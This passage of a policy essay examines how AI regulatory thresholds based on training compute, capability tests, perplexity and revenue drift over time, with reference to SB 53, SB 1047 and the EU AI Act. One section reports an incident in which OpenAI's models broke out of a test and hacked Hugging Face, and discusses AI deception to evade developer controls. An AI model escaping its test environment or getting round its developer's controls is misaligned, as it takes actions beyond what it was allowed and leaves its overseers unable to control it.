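The table turns these totals into yearly averages. Its last column uses each average to calculate how much compute would be needed three years later to match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in late 2023.

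| Estimate | Total gain | Average gain per year | Compute to match the model after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 44× | 1.7× | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× | 6.5 × 10^23 |
| The same, with Whitfill's correction | about 2,200× | 2.0× | 1.2 × 10^24 |

Spread over eleven years, Whitfill's correction only lowers the yearly gain from 2.5-fold to twofold. If the historical pace had continued, a developer at the end of 2026 could match the older language model with an eighth of the compute at the twofold rate, or a fifteenth at the 2.5-fold rate.

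It may not have continued at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain had come from. They trained small models, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers favoured before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped.

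Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain only when they varied the scale. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which replaced an earlier design, the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, and they estimate that it was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels.

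Extending the curves to 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a new balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text produced 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The new balance came after researchers realised in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for their data. This is a very long extrapolation, since the biggest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. But it explains why small-scale experiments had found so little of the progress that the historical record suggested.

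Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves a larger share of compute in larger runs. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, might save a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP but three-quarters in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

If gains depend on scale, small developers benefit less from new methods than the averages imply, and models trained with 10^22 FLOP are probably not closing the gap with GPT-4 by a factor of 2.5 each year. Models near the legal thresholds benefit more. But the switch to transformers can't be repeated, and GPT-4 was already a transformer when the EU settled on 10^25 FLOP. How far that threshold has drifted depends on methods developers have found since 2023, which the historical estimates don't cover.

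### Reinforcement learning, distillation and thinking time

Even a perfect estimate of pre-training efficiency would miss much of the recent progress, because a lot of a model's ability now comes from later stages.

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show this, during a debate about how companies might agree to slow the most advanced AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record of pre-training loss, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's. Pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out anything the model gains afterwards.

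The next table lists the loss figures and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The numbers come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. Lower loss is better, but the two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
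|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost equally good pre-training, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had much better pre-training than either but scored 12 points lower than o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain must also come from o3's lengthy reasoning before it answers.

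California and the European Commission both include reinforcement learning in the legal count. But the same number of operations can now produce models of very different ability, depending on how the developer divides them between stages of training. Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training has held up less well than the legal count, because they made it before post-training had produced jumps in ability like o3's.

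In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the capabilities index rises almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speed-up roughly coincided with leading developers' turn to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's loss figures as evidence that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work after pre-training, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

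AI models could keep improving even if pre-training did not. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with equally good pre-training, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores for open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, about half of their progress would also continue without better pre-training.

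Pre-training is improving quickly again, though. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The figures cover only 13 models and one body of text, OpenAI's own code. They also can't show how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than bigger runs, and only better methods would make a compute threshold drift.

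Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a different gap. Developers usually do this because the small model will be cheaper to run. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, it also fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's answers. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. The same base model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning instead.

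Suppose a developer has a 400-billion-parameter model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The developer has it write a trillion tokens of text, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, then uses another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including the new text. Under the Commission's rules, the small model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. If the large model's training counted as well, the total would be about 5.3 × 10^25. A reader can tell little from the lower figure about where the small model's abilities came from.

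Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses when people run it. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so a 500-token answer takes 10^14 operations. If a user lets the same model work through five million tokens of reasoning and trial solutions, it performs 10^18 operations, ten thousand times as many, and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed.

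Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that greater capability would come from bigger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes how some models now keep improving when they get more compute for a task than they ever had for one in training. Such a model can be safe in a test that uses little compute and more capable when someone with a large budget runs it, even though its training compute is the same in both cases.

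High running costs at least limit who can use a model this way. A criminal who must spend thousands of dollars on computing for each attempt is worse off than one whose model succeeds straight away. But those costs fall as hardware improves, and by then the model has long since been released.

### Hooker's critique

In 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that compute thresholds as governments had designed them were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Smaller models kept overtaking larger ones. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computation during use all improved models without adding much to training compute. She also thought scaling laws were a poor guide to the particular abilities a model would have, although they predict loss quite well.

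One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 outperformed it with only 8 billion. The difference in size somewhat exaggerates the change, since Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for the small Llama. The compute required therefore fell fivefold in under a year, which is still faster than any of the averages above. However, this comparison covers only two models, and Falcon was not especially efficient.

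Heim and Koessler reply that a crude measure is good enough for a first filter. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute predicts risk imprecisely. It is a weaker answer to the concern that a fixed threshold will increasingly miss models it should catch, because those models never reach the later tests.

Pilz, Heim and Brown had offered a better answer in 2023, arguing that efficiency gains also help the leading developers. A company that can spend 10^26 FLOP will use a new method to build a more capable model than anyone has built before, while smaller rivals use it to match what the leader could do a year or two earlier. New dangers should therefore appear first in the largest training runs, which a compute threshold will catch. Governments and companies will then have some time to prepare before smaller developers can reproduce the dangerous ability.

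This would keep a threshold useful for catching new dangers, but not for catching every model above a certain level of ability. It also depends on the leading developers continuing to train their best models with more compute than the threshold. Little more than a year after California's governor signed SB 53, Anthropic gave reason to doubt that this holds for the state's threshold.

### Anthropic's disclosure

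On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many had taken much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also said that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

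Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a stronger prediction the same day. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Compute would still be perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But the total used in one training run would no longer indicate much about what the model can do.

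The disclosure may also explain why nobody has identified most of the models above 10^26 FLOP that Kumar and Manning forecast. At least at Anthropic, many models that outsiders might have placed above the threshold seem to have been below it.

It also gives a rough idea of how much efficiency has improved. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Any Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have been more capable than Grok 4, so if it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, it used under a fifth of the compute. This comparison overstates Anthropic's efficiency gain, because GPT-5 was already about as good as Grok 4 with a smaller training run.

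McCandlish did not give a total for any model, say which ones were below the threshold, or explain most of the accounting method. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish later said the figure included reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. That clarification settles the most important question, but it leaves open whether Anthropic counted the compute it used to generate training data, or the compute for training a larger Claude model whose outputs were then used to train a smaller one. Either could matter for a model near the threshold.

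It is also unclear whether Anthropic's best models were below 10^26. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" would still be true if the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. He guesses that Fable 5 took around 3 × 10^26, and that the models under the threshold were probably versions of the smaller Opus, such as 4.5 to 4.8. His guesses deserve only modest weight, because he infers them from prices and hardware and had previously put the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26. But if he is right about Fable, the reply by Pilz, Heim and Brown still holds for the most capable models, for now. He also estimates that the training methods new in 2026 reduce the compute needed by about a factor of three. If so, a developer using them could match Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold.

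Anthropic had reasons to publish the claim, which supports its argument that governments should look at what models can do as well as at compute, and also advertises the company's efficiency. But keeping training compute secret has commercial value. McCandlish also said that the lower threshold Anthropic has proposed, 10^25, would probably affect his company more than most of its competitors. Companies rarely volunteer that a law doesn't cover their products, so the basic claim is fairly credible even without the totals.

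SB 53 applies to a company once it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP, and a large company must then publish a safety framework. The company remains covered even if it then releases smaller models. But the law requires a transparency report with a new release only if the model is above the line, so a company could release a frontier model below it without one. If Kaplan is right about the future, a company might stay at the frontier without ever coming under the law.

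The European threshold has held up better because it is ten times lower. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is below SB 53's threshold but well above the one at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Some of the Claude models that used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP could be close to the European threshold, although nothing McCandlish said shows that any of them fell below it.

### Why did SB 53 not cover the Hugging Face hack?

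In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but by August it was asking the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

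The incident seems like something a frontier AI law should cover, but SB 53 did not cover it. McCandlish blames the compute threshold, saying that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone left the incident outside the rules. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state instead said that the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which most naturally refers to the severity of the incident, not the size of the model.

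SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the version signed in 2025 recognises four kinds:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or steals or alters them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident)
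- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A break-in at a software company is unlikely to injure anybody or cost a billion dollars. That leaves the rule on deception, which might not apply either. OpenAI's models escaped during a test, so lawyers could argue about what the test was designed to provoke. They could also argue about whether the models deceived OpenAI or simply found a way out that nobody had blocked.

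All four definitions also require a frontier model, meaning one above 10^26 FLOP. If OpenAI's models were below that, the hack was not reportable, however serious it was. So McCandlish and the state could both be right, and either reason alone would be enough to make the hack unreportable. The state's reason is better supported, because the definitions are narrow enough to exclude most hacks of this kind whatever the model's size. McCandlish's depends on how much compute OpenAI's models took, which outsiders can't check without figures from OpenAI.

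Even if California had lowered its threshold to 10^25 before July, OpenAI would probably still have had no duty to report the hack unless the state had also broadened its definition of an incident.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho's newspaper that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly than SB 53. It would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. But it applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. If the compute threshold kept the Hugging Face hack outside SB 53, SB 1047 would not have covered it either.

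## Do thresholds based on capability or revenue drift too?

If training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, lawmakers could instead base the threshold on the model's capabilities or the company's size. AI companies already apply capability thresholds to their own models, and SB 53 has a revenue test alongside its compute threshold. Both kinds of threshold drift, but for different reasons.

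### A described ability, a test and a pass mark

Whoever writes a capability threshold has to describe an ability, choose a test for it and set a pass mark. One ability in Anthropic's safety policy, for example, was fully automating the work of a junior researcher at the company. Anthropic's staff tested for this with programming and machine-learning tasks and set a cutoff score. If a model scored below the cutoff, the company could rule out the ability without much further argument.

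In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the pass marks, according to its system card (the safety report published with a model). Anthropic did not conclude that the model could replace a junior researcher. None of the 18 staff it asked, most of them heavy users of its coding tool, thought the model could. They may well have been right, but outsiders can't check their opinions the way they can check a score, and they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

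Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. They can write a harder test, but doing so is taking longer. Palazzolo reports in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder* that models can now work on a task for hours or days, so testing them can take as long.

Tests also leak into training data, because developers train on internet text that includes published test questions. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Moghaddam gave models only the written description of a software bug and asked which file contained it. For bugs from a popular coding test, models named the right file up to 76% of the time without seeing the code. For projects outside the test, they did so at most 53% of the time, so memorization probably explains some of the higher figure. A leaked test makes models look more capable than they are,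 so a threshold based on its scores becomes over-inclusive.

Better prompting and tools cause the opposite error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, when it came out in November 2025. Within weeks, a start-up called Poetiq had written a program that made the model propose, check and revise its answers. This raised its score to 54% and the cost per puzzle from about $0.81 to $31. If the threshold had been 50%, Gemini 3 Pro would have been under it at release and over it by Christmas, with no change to its parameters.

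Scores vary even without new tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* finds that several testing programs use different prompts and settings, even for simple multiple-choice questions. One program sets the randomness of the model's answers at 0.5 by default and another at 1.0. A law with a threshold based on test scores would have to specify such details too, or a developer could choose the set-up in which its model scores lowest.

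Thresholds for biological weapons are usually based on "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what a person could get elsewhere. Suppose novices complete 20% of a laboratory plan correctly with a search engine and 60% with a new model, a threefold uplift. Three years later, novices can complete 50% with free AI tools. A newer model that raises this to 75% gives an uplift of only 1.5, so it would fall below a threshold of twofold uplift even though it is more dangerous than the first model.

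OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 deals with this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, much as a price index uses a base year. There is no clear public case of a company clearing a dangerous model because the baseline had improved. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, met a related problem in its trial of how much AI speeds up programmers. In February 2026 it announced that it was redesigning the trial, partly because many participants were withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI.

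Companies can also rewrite their own thresholds. In the same April 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Such changes are deliberate, so they aren't strictly drift, but a threshold is still weaker if the company it is meant to restrain can change it.

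In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wants to turn such company policies into "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. That would make it harder for a company to change its own bar, but officials would have to replace saturated and leaked tests, perhaps several times a year.

A capability threshold is most likely to miss developers who do little testing. A company has a score for biological uplift only if somebody has run a trial to measure it, and a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model may never run one.

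### A limit on perplexity

When Pachocki published OpenAI's pre-training losses in November 2026, he also proposed basing a limit on them. Developers would agree not to go past a certain level of perplexity "and other measurements" until they had met a concrete goal in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning, a method OpenAI finds less and less reliable.

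Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm:

log-perplexity = average of ln(1 ÷ probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39. This average is the log-perplexity, which is the same as the pre-training loss. The perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, so the model is as uncertain as if four tokens were equally likely.

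Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is normal, those scores correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at scores between roughly 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2.

OpenAI may reach 0.70 soon. Faisal mentions a model that has already reached about 0.76. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

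Pachocki's main argument for the measure is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text, which is equivalent to learning to compress it, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. On this view, later training mostly harnesses abilities the model already has. Benchmarks go stale within months, whereas anyone can measure perplexity on fresh text, and the result means the same thing no matter how much of the research AI has done. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

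Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit also doesn't loosen when researchers find more efficient training methods, because it treats a model that reaches 0.70 the same way even if training took a tenth of the compute.

Pachocki himself names four difficulties. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list and discuss them in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

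One problem is that developers' figures are hard to compare. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), and this lowers its perplexity per token. Two models might have the same total uncertainty, 90, for a passage. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.90. If the other splits it into 130, the figure is 0.69, and its model seems to be in Pachocki's danger zone even though it predicts the passage no better.

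The correction is easy. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies each model's log-perplexity by its own number of tokens to recover the total, then divides by the same number for every model. Testers would also have to agree on the text and the procedure, because *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) found that input length shifts the scores. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could settle all this fairly easily, and they are probably right.

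It is harder to connect the number with any particular danger, so whoever chose the first limit would largely be guessing. Pachocki says that he doesn't know which abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them yet. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that researchers have generally considered predictions of test scores from loss unreliable. They got better predictions by working directly from the training budget.

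Some of every text is unpredictable, so there is a floor below which no model can lower perplexity. Nobody knows what that floor is either. If it is 0.60 on OpenAI's data, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.30, the same step removes about an eighth.

The remaining difficulty is progress after pre-training, which makes a perplexity limit drift. At the same perplexity, the open models that Ivanov studied gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half as fast as the best open models improved. At that rate, a model at the limit in three years would score about 21 points higher than one at the limit today. That is close to the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Anthropic's version of the index. Critics had wondered whether using computer code as the test text distorted OpenAI's figures, but Ivanov got much the same result with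 web pages.

If that holds for closed models too, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov thinks this is better than nothing and might even be the right amount of slowing.

Kaplan is more critical of a limit on loss because of the same weakness. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese account of the reply, he notes that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also expects that it would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

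A developer could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that at once, but subtler methods exist. Some honest changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens together, would also look like cheating. Kaplan thinks a developer could worsen its loss figure with almost no downside. Compute is much harder to game this way.

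Larsen and colleagues worry more about what they call overhang. They consider a simple version of the proposal, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Researchers would keep finding better methods without using them. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit, and anyone who stole the methods could use them immediately. They also think existing pre-trained models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

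They still favour the proposal, though less than other ways of slowing development, because a delay is worth having and a first standard can be amended. They would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into better methods. The argument depends heavily on the standard being amended, since otherwise Ivanov's 6.9 points a year would accumulate, as inflation did under the forty-shilling rule.

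Along with loss, Kaplan would track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover what perplexity leaves out, but they again rely on tests that can saturate and baselines that can move.

A perplexity limit would miss a company that takes someone else's pre-trained model and does only the later training. It would also fit some models badly, because perplexity does not apply directly to models that learn by filling in gaps in a text, as Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* explains. Several well-known protein models learned this way.

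### Revenue and the size of the company

SB 53 uses a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold. A company that has trained a model above the compute threshold is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and only large developers have to publish a safety framework. SB 1047 would have adjusted its cost threshold for inflation, but SB 53 has no such adjustment for the $500 million, so the figure will stay the same unless legislators act on the state's yearly review.

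Inflation lowers the figure slowly:

real value after n years = $500 million ÷ (1 + inflation)^n

At 3% inflation, $500 million will be worth $372 million in today's money after ten years. At that rate, it would lose seven-eighths of its value in 70 years, while forty shillings took four centuries to lose the same share.

Growth in the industry works much faster. The table shows how long a company with $50 million in revenue takes to reach the threshold.

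| Growth in revenue per year | Years to go from $50 million to $500 million |
|---|---|
| 3% (inflation only) | 78 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 100% | 3.3 |
| 200% | 2.1 |

The lower rows are realistic for a successful AI company. Anthropic said in September 2025 that its annualized revenue had grown from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months.

The threshold also shrinks relative to the industry. If AI companies together earn $50 billion in one year, $500 million is 1% of the total. If their revenue then doubles every year, $500 million is only 0.125% of the total three years later. Inflation of 3% a year would reduce its real value by only about 8% over the same period.

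Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the $500 million threshold. If legislators wanted to spare companies that cannot afford the paperwork, only inflation will make the figure outdated, because a company with that much revenue can pay for a safety team no matter how rich its rivals become. If they wanted to single out the industry's leaders, the figure will soon be far too low. The first purpose seems more likely, since the compute threshold was meant to identify the leading models.

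SB 53 requires a framework only from companies that meet both tests, so drift in one can't make up for drift in the other. A company that earns $900 million but trains no model with more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier developer, and lowering the revenue threshold would not change that. A company that earns $300 million and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP has to issue transparency reports and report serious incidents, but does not need a framework.

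A revenue test misses laboratories that have money but no sales. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, without having released a product. State laboratories and developers that give their models away could escape too. The test can also count a company as large because of revenue unrelated to AI. Aramco takes in over $1 billion a day, nearly all from oil and gas, so it would count as large if it trained a single frontier model, even if the model earned nothing.

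In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the few companies at the frontier as organisations, instead of attaching duties to each model that meets a technical definition. They suggest a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks that concern them depend on how a company operates, including how well it guards its secrets and how it uses models internally before release, rather than on the properties of one model.

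Anthropic's disclosure about its compute has strengthened the case for a spending threshold. A company whose training runs fall below 10^26 FLOP is unlikely to fall below a spending threshold too, because it will probably spend the savings on more research.

Spending thresholds do drift, and come to cover too many companies. Suppose a law covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and a smaller developer now spends $125 million. If its budget grows 3.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates the cost of leading training runs does, it will reach the threshold in 20 months, or in three years if the budget only doubles each year. Legislators could fairly easily correct this by raising the figure, because no comparable trend makes the threshold cover too few companies.

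Dangerous models need not be expensive to copy. A group with $5 million might fine-tune a downloaded model, or distil a large one into a small one, and end up with much of an ability that cost the original developer billions. No sensible revenue or spending threshold would be low enough to cover such a group. Lawmakers would need a different rule for it, perhaps one on hacking itself or on the sale of synthetic DNA.

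## If a compute threshold were indexed, what should it be indexed to?

Congress ties the merger threshold to national income, and a legislature could tie a compute threshold to an index too, but it would first have to choose one. The early-1600s equivalent of the forty-shilling threshold ranges from about £4 to £11, depending on whether it is indexed to wages, the cost of living or food prices. All three measures raise the franchise threshold, whereas for compute the choice between sensible indexes determines whether the threshold rises or falls.

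### Three purposes and three formulas

Suppose lawmakers chose the original threshold, T0, to spare developers with small budgets. The cost of reaching the threshold then has to stay constant. Chips improve, so the same money buys more operations every year, and the threshold has to rise just as fast:

threshold after n years = T0 × h^n

Here h is the yearly gain in hardware price-performance.

Lawmakers might instead have chosen T0 because models trained with that much compute could do something dangerous. Better methods let a developer produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so this threshold has to fall:

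threshold after n years = T0 ÷ a^n

Here a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If methods become twice as efficient in a year, the threshold has to halve. A threshold written in effective compute would have the same result with no change to the number, because effective compute already includes the efficiency gain.

Or lawmakers may want to cover only the leaders, perhaps because they expect new dangers to appear there before anywhere else. They can then use a frontier-relative threshold:

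threshold = s × largest training run to date

The threshold might be set at a fixed share s of the compute used in the largest training run, such as a tenth. If the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, so does the threshold, and after n years it is T0 × g^n, where T0 is the starting threshold.

Starting from 10^26 FLOP, three years at round, illustrative rates give these results:

| What stays constant | Yearly rate | Calculation | Threshold after three years |
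|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching the threshold | h = 1.4 | 10^26 × 2.74 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Capability at the threshold | a = 3 | 10^26 ÷ 27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Distance from the largest run | g = 4 | 10^26 × 64 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

The highest figure is about 1,700 times the lowest. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP in the third year would be far above the thresholds based on cost and capability, and well below the one based on the largest run.

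Using measured rates changes the size of these figures but not their direction. The next table uses a low, a middle and a high rate for each.

| What stays constant | Yearly rates | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1.36, 1.49, 1.66 | 2.5, 3.3 or 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Capability | 1.8, 2.5, 5.3 | 1.7 × 10^25, 6.4 × 10^24 or 6.7 × 10^23 |
| Distance from the largest run | 2.3, 4, 5 | 1.2 × 10^27, 6.4 × 10^27 or 1.25 × 10^28 |

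The hardware rates are Epoch AI's average and the ends of its confidence interval. The rates for algorithms are Ho and colleagues' estimate and its interval. For the largest training run, fourfold is the growth Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, and fivefold is Epoch AI's recent figure for leading language models. The low rate, 2.3, is the observed growth in the record between Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and September 2026, when Grok 4 still held the record.

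The cost-based threshold is the least uncertain, since its highest value is less than twice its lowest. The capability-based threshold varies by a factor of 25. Even that range may be too narrow, because the underlying data end in 2023 and measure pre-training loss, which doesn't capture later gains from reinforcement learning.

A threshold lowered to track a fixed capability also becomes much cheaper to reach, because it takes fewer operations and each operation costs less. At the middle rates, the cost falls about 3.7-fold a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $154 million at October 2026 rents. If rents followed hardware prices, a run at the lowered threshold three years later would cost about $3 million, which many start-ups could afford. Lawmakers who want to keep covering models of a given capability therefore have to cover smaller and smaller developers, or exempt them some other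 way.

### SB 1047's cost test

California's legislature passed a version of the cost formula in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to price the compute at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began. From 2026, the dollar figure would have risen each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100.

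A model had to pass both tests, so the real threshold was whichever was higher:

effective threshold = the larger of 10^26 and ($100 million ÷ market price of one operation)

At October 2026 rents, $100 million pays for about 6.5 × 10^25 operations on H100 chips working with 16-bit numbers at half their peak speed. That is below the compute figure, so the cost test would have exempted nobody. It would have begun to exempt developers once an H100 rented for less than about $1.78 an hour. But a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers would get about twice as many operations, or 1.3 × 10^26 for $100 million, so the cost test would already be raising its threshold.

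Once the cost test became the binding one, the threshold would have risen with hardware price-performance without any amendment. The inflation adjustment affects the rate of increase only slightly. If price-performance improves by 49% a year after inflation and prices rise by 3%, $100 million buys 49% more operations each year with the adjustment and 45% more without it.

Using market prices also kept the test fair between developers. By the end of 2025, a company that bought its chips spent about $18 million on them per 10^26 FLOP. If the bill had used each developer's own chip costs, the richest companies could have trained models of more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP without being covered, while a smaller rival renting the same chips would have been covered at a fraction of that size.

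In *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Midha argued that the bill's 10^26 threshold would soon cover many models besides the largest ones and would hurt start-ups. The cost test in the bill's final text addresses most of this objection, since it would have exempted a start-up that could train such a model for $60 million.

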